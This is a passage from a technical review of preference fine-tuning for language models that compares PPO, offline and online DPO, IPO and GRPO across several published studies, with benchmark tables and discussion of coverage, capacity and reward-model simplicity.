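| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |

The choice of dataset mattered about nine times as much as the choice of algorithm, since PPO's averages range over 6.3 points across datasets. Ivison and colleagues report that PPO improves safety by 2.3 points on average, but all of that gain comes from Chatbot Arena, a dataset whose volunteer labellers apparently preferred more toxic responses. Training on it lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO, so PPO may have scored higher because it followed the labellers' preferences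 less closely. Benchmarks of this kind measure useful skills and do not measure how close a policy is to the preference-optimal one.

They also changed the reward model while keeping PPO. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion raised the policy's average score only from 62.2 to 62.8, although its accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 53% to 58%. Training the smaller reward model on a broader mixture of data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of ranking accuracy, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the resulting policy was slightly worse. In the earlier calculation, too, the reward model that better predicted labellers' choices produced the worse policy.

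A separate reward model can also score responses to unlabelled prompts, which offline DPO cannot use. With the 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the mathematics benchmark's own training set, PPO raised accuracy from the starting model's 46% to 62%. However, adding unlabelled mathematics and coding prompts to a general mixture did not help overall.

In both studies, switching from DPO to PPO changes the loss and the source of the responses together. It also adds a reward model, which may generalise differently from the policy's implicit reward. The results therefore cannot establish that PPO's advantage comes from a limited policy class.

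### The same loss, offline or fresh samples

Online DPO, which Guo and colleagues proposed with AI feedback in 2024, allows a cleaner comparison because the loss can stay the same while the preference pairs change. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues asked in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) when new samples from the policy help, even though the reward model that scores them was trained on the original pairs.

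The experiments use three tasks in which the true reward depends only on a response's length. In the first, shorter is always better, so the reference policy rarely produces the best responses. In the second, the best length is the dataset's average of 203, which the reference policy already favours. The third also rewards short responses, but most of its preference data consist of truncated text unlike the reference policy's output.

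The PPO experiments varied how many responses the policy generated before training on them. With a larger batch, the policy has changed more by the time it trains on the last responses, so those responses are less fresh. Fresher samples led to faster improvement when short responses were best, and the gaps were widest on the truncated data. Freshness made little difference when the reference policy already favoured the right length. The benefit therefore depends on how far the policy has to move, as coverage theory would predict.

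Tajwar and colleagues also ran DPO on fresh samples ranked by the reward model. On both tasks that reward short responses, this online DPO improved faster than PPO and offline DPO and reached a better policy. When the reward favoured responses of average length, all the methods did about equally well. They caution that online DPO will not always beat PPO. The reward model only has to learn to measure length in these tasks, so the results give little evidence of how the methods compare on preferences that are hard to score.

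Training on fresher samples also raised the score for two other online algorithms in a test on AlpacaFarm with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. A stored reward model replaced human labellers in this test.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss for both online and offline training. They relabelled the pairs in four public datasets with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, whose labels they treated as ground truth. Offline training used these pairs directly. For online training, they trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on the same pairs and used it to label the policy's new responses, so the online runs received no additional ground-truth labels.

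Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so that a method could not win merely by moving further from it. Online training generally had the higher win rate at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with the largest differences on summarisation and helpfulness. Tuning favoured the offline method, because they used a single group of settings for online training but searched over learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths for offline IPO.

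One experiment tested coverage by saving every pair from an online run and training a new policy on those pairs in random order. Although the new policy saw the same responses and labels, on most datasets it did little better than a policy from ordinary offline training. On Chatbot Arena, it came close to the online result. Heavy shuffling hurt performance, but a small amount did not.

The order of the pairs could not have mattered if both runs had reached a unique minimum of the same loss on the same pairs. One possible explanation is that an online run ends with pairs from its latest policies, so its final updates correct errors on responses the policy currently gives. Random order mixes in responses the policy no longer gives or does not yet give. A limited policy class would make this more harmful, because fitting those responses can worsen the fit elsewhere. However, incomplete optimisation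 could produce the same result.

The experiment with larger policies is consistent with both interpretations. At 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and training on the shuffled data narrowed considerably in two of three tasks, as expected if limited capacity contributes to it. The gap between online training and ordinary offline training narrowed much more slowly. Tang and colleagues also reduced the batch size and number of steps for the larger models, so capacity was not the only change.

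Offline IPO barely improved on the starting model when the online method's final policy wrote both responses in every pair, even though those responses were better. It worked better on pairs in which the starting model wrote at least one response. To improve a particular model with offline training, developers should therefore compare responses close to that model's own, even if a stronger model could write better ones.

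A policy's accuracy in ranking the original pairs was a poor predictor of the quality of its responses. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs correctly, while online policies ranked at most 50% correctly but wrote better responses. Both kinds of policy ranked pairs of their own responses no better than chance. An optimal policy would do better, so Tang and colleagues conclude that all their policies were far from optimal. The results on where DPO converges may therefore describe these runs poorly, because the runs had not converged.

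The gap also depended on the loss. With a loss that trained only on the winning response of each pair and did not lower the probability of the losing one, the shuffled data gave nearly the same results as online training. The gap may therefore have different causes in different algorithms.

### The same samples, different losses

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simpler relative of PPO. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts their average reward from the reward of each. For example, if one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer gets 0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. The update makes responses with positive values more probable and those with negative values less probable.

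Every run started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In offline DPO, this starting model generated all the training responses. In online DPO and GRPO, the current policy generated them. Semi-online DPO generated them with a copy of the policy, which was refreshed after a fixed number of training steps.

For mathematics, a program checked each answer. For general instructions, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, and DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair. GPT-4o judged the responses on the two instruction benchmarks. Two columns in one of the paper's tables appear to be swapped, so the figures here use the order that agrees with the paper's other results.

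| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Fresh samples made a large difference, especially on AlpacaEval 2, where offline DPO improved only about a quarter as much as online DPO. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered little in mathematics, and each scored higher on one of the instruction benchmarks. Refreshing the sampling copy of the model only every 100 steps also worked in mathematics, with 58.9% on Math500. The standard errors there are 1.1 to 1.3 points for the online and semi-online methods, so these methods are hard to tell apart.

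Two further tests support the same conclusion. DPO normally uses one pair from each group of responses. Using every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer instead did not substantially improve performance. Adding the GRPO loss to that version also made little difference.

The earlier update rules suggest why the loss may matter so little. In the one-parameter example, online DPO's different weighting of errors lowered its objective value by only 0.002. Shi and colleagues analyse a sampling method that reduces the difference further. It chooses pairs more often when their implicit rewards are far apart, which offsets the flattening of the logistic curve. To a first approximation, the online DPO update then points in the same direction as the RLHF update. However, this approximation holds only when errors are small, and they may remain large if the policy class cannot express the optimum.

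Lanchantin and colleagues give strong evidence about the effect of fresh samples, but they do not compare the methods as estimators of the same target. In some runs they updated the reference policy along with the copy of the policy that generated responses, so the KL penalty no longer tied the policy to its starting point. They also did not match the methods by KL divergence. When they kept the reference fixed in online DPO on mathematics, responses became much shorter and the reward fell.

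The labels also differ from those in most preference datasets. In mathematics, the checker labelled every new answer correctly, so online training included information about the policy's own mistakes that a fixed set of comparisons would not contain. For general instructions, the reward model had a known preference for long responses, and the policies' responses grew longer during training. Online DPO on general instructions lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both tasks together avoided this drop and reached 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2.

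None of these studies varied how far the labellers' preferences departed from the Bradley-Terry model. The preference models in Tang and colleagues' experiment took both responses as input and so could produce cyclic preferences, but the study did not measure how often they did. The experiments therefore provide evidence about coverage and, less directly, capacity, but not about the effect of inconsistent preferences.

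### A reward model that adds no information

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why online training should help when the reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO. By the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, no calculation on a dataset can increase the information it holds about the labellers. Fitting a reward model is such a calculation, and scoring new responses with that model adds no new judgements from the labellers. If the reward model and the policy also have matching classes, the two methods have the same optimum, as shown earlier.

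They tested for the gap under conditions as close to this ideal as they could. Using Pythia models on TL;DR summaries, they trained a reward model on the same pairs as DPO, from the same checkpoint with one added layer. The policy then generated 25 summaries for each prompt, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair. The online runs used DPO on these new pairs, with the same settings as the offline runs.

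Online DPO still won more comparisons than offline DPO when GPT-4o judged the outputs across three random seeds. Both methods took the same number of gradient steps, so longer training was not the reason. A further round of training that started from the finished DPO policy also improved it, without new human labels.

Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations. One is that the new pairs add no information but save computation, just as extra digits make a Sudoku easier even when the original ones already determine the solution. If so, more pairs should help further, but they nearly tripled the number of prompts and saw almost no improvement.

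Another hypothesis is that a reward model can learn from a wider variety of data than a policy can. To test this, they replaced the human comparisons with pairs written only by the starting model and labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO from the starting model then only matched offline DPO, but online DPO from the finished DPO policy still improved that policy.

This test is more informative about the source of the gain than about the explanation it was meant to rule out. Scoring more responses with a learned reward model helped when they came from the improved policy, but not when they came from the original distribution. In the main experiment, the human comparisons came from many different models, so even a round of responses sampled from the starting model moved the pairs closer to the policy being trained. That agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that pairs near the starting model work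 best offline.

The gap might also arise because offline DPO constrains the policy too weakly, since its loss does not control the probability of responses outside the data. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it is the whole cause, because DPO with an added KL penalty still performs worse than online methods. They also used samples from the policy to compute an objective that combines the likelihood of the data with the KL divergence. An extra online round improved this objective, so offline DPO had not fully optimised it.

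### Judging and generating

The last piece of evidence came from comparing three reward functions built on the same network. The first, an ordinary reward model, reads the whole response and returns one score. The second sums the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. The third, the DPO implicit reward, subtracts the reference policy's log-probabilities from that sum. On held-out human comparisons, the ordinary reward model assigned the highest likelihood to the labellers' choices, and the DPO reward the lowest. The ranking was the same when each model selected the best of many summaries.

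Swamy and colleagues conclude that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. In many computer science problems, checking a proposed solution likewise takes much less work than finding it. Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a maze. A model can judge a route by recognising whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but it needs to know which way to turn at every junction to produce one.

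They then suppose that the true reward is a relatively simple function and that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. Under these assumptions, the reward model finds a simple function that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning turns it into a policy. That policy may be complicated, but it is always the best policy for a simple reward. RLHF therefore searches only among policies of that kind, while DPO searches the whole policy class. They prove that DPO would reach the same result if it were restricted to the same policies and the policy class could express the solution, but they know of no practical way to impose the restriction other than training a reward model first.

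This answer is consistent with the data processing inequality. The comparisons contain the same information in both cases, but a learner with a limited number of them also relies on assumptions about which functions are likely. RLHF favours simple rewards, while DPO favours simple policies. In the earlier two-token example, the reward was simpler than the policy, because the policy also had to learn the value of the first token.

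In support of their premise, Swamy and colleagues report that the size of the reward model hardly affected how well it chose the best summary. A reward model much smaller than the policy did about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier case in which developers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

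A larger reward model may bring no improvement simply because the comparisons are too few or too noisy, so the test is weaker evidence than it seems about how hard the reward is to represent. The result may also be specific to summaries. On a broader range of tasks, Ivison and colleagues found that choosing the best of 16 responses raised the average score by 5.8 points with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and by 10.3 points with a 70-billion-parameter one.

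The simplicity of the reward also cannot explain all the evidence on fresh samples. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same checker or reward model to label the pairs for offline and online DPO, yet online DPO did much better. Online training from a fixed set of human comparisons may need a reward model that is easy to learn, but the policy must also learn from that model's labels on responses it is likely to give.

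It is less clear how the explanation relates to misspecification. Shi and colleagues treat the gap between judging and generating as a case in which the reward model can express the true reward but the policy class excludes the optimal policy. Swamy and colleagues describe a statistical difference, in which the policy class may contain a good policy that is hard to find with the available data. On their account, DPO would catch up given enough preference comparisons, whereas if the policy class is too small, DPO's disadvantage would persist however many there were. None of the experiments described here trains both methods on increasing numbers of comparisons with the policy and the KL divergence held fixed, which would help to separate the two accounts.

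### Online learning without deliberate exploration

The studies above label fresh responses with a learned reward model or a program. A developer who can keep asking human labellers must also decide whether the policy should sometimes try unpromising responses to learn about them. Most developers instead use a *greedy* method, which fits a reward to all the comparisons so far, optimises the policy against it with a KL penalty, and collects the next comparisons from that policy.

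*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) explains why this can work. Wu and colleagues had earlier measured *regret*, the total shortfall from the optimal regularised policy, and showed that a greedy method's regret grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. Kang measures only whether the learned reward ranks the best response first, and proves that the total loss from wrong choices stays below a fixed limit under this measure.

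The two measures can differ in the example with three responses. Suppose that the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0 and the learned rewards are 0.9, 1.5 and 0.2. Both rewards are highest for response 2, so Kang's regret is zero. At $\beta = 1$ with a uniform reference policy, the resulting policy gives response 2 a probability of 0.55 instead of the optimal 0.67, and its objective value is 0.03 below the optimum.

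The proof assumes that the best response to each prompt beats every other by at least a fixed margin. Any candidate reward that leads to a large enough mistake then fits the preferences worse by some minimum amount. The chance that noise in the labels hides this difference falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. For instance, if the chance of a wrong choice after $t$ comparisons were $e^{-0.01t}$, the expected total number of wrong choices would be at most about 100, however long the process ran.

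Deliberate exploration is unnecessary because the KL penalty keeps the policy random. With bounded rewards, the policy continues to give every response that the reference policy gives, so evidence about each one keeps arriving. But with rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, it could in theory give a response 500 million times less often than the reference policy does.

Kang proves a similar result for offline learning from the reference policy's responses, where the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the theorem does not explain why online methods beat offline ones. Both results cover the equivalent form of DPO, provided that the class contains the true reward. The one-parameter example with skewed counts violates both this condition and the condition on sampling. In that example, DPO ranks response 1 first however many labels it receives, and a developer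 who relied on that ranking would lose a reward of 1 every time.

The margin is another strong requirement for text, because many prompts have several equally good answers, and a small change of wording can produce a response that nobody could reliably distinguish from the best one. Kang defends the condition as restricting the analysis to differences that matter to users. A version that treated all nearly optimal responses as correct would be closer to how developers use language models.

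### What developers have used

In 2024, Xu and colleagues wrote that the developers of commercial systems such as ChatGPT and Claude used reward models and reinforcement learning, while DPO often led on academic benchmarks. Ivison and colleagues named Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct as successful open models trained with DPO. By 2025, according to Lanchantin and colleagues, GRPO was widely used for online training after its success with models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1.

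For those models, much of the reward comes from correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. Because every new response can be labelled reliably, the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning no longer depends on how to learn from a fixed set of human comparisons. Online DPO is still an option there, and the results on mathematics give little reason to expect it to perform worse than GRPO.

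Unlike offline DPO, online DPO must generate and score responses, but each update uses only two responses per prompt, which takes less memory than training on a whole group. Semi-online DPO lets a developer generate many responses in parallel between refreshes, an advantage that grows with the size of the model. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that DPO training often diverged suddenly, and that a larger stabilising constant in the optimiser made this less frequent. Refreshing the copy every 100 steps worked well for mathematics but was too unstable on general instructions.
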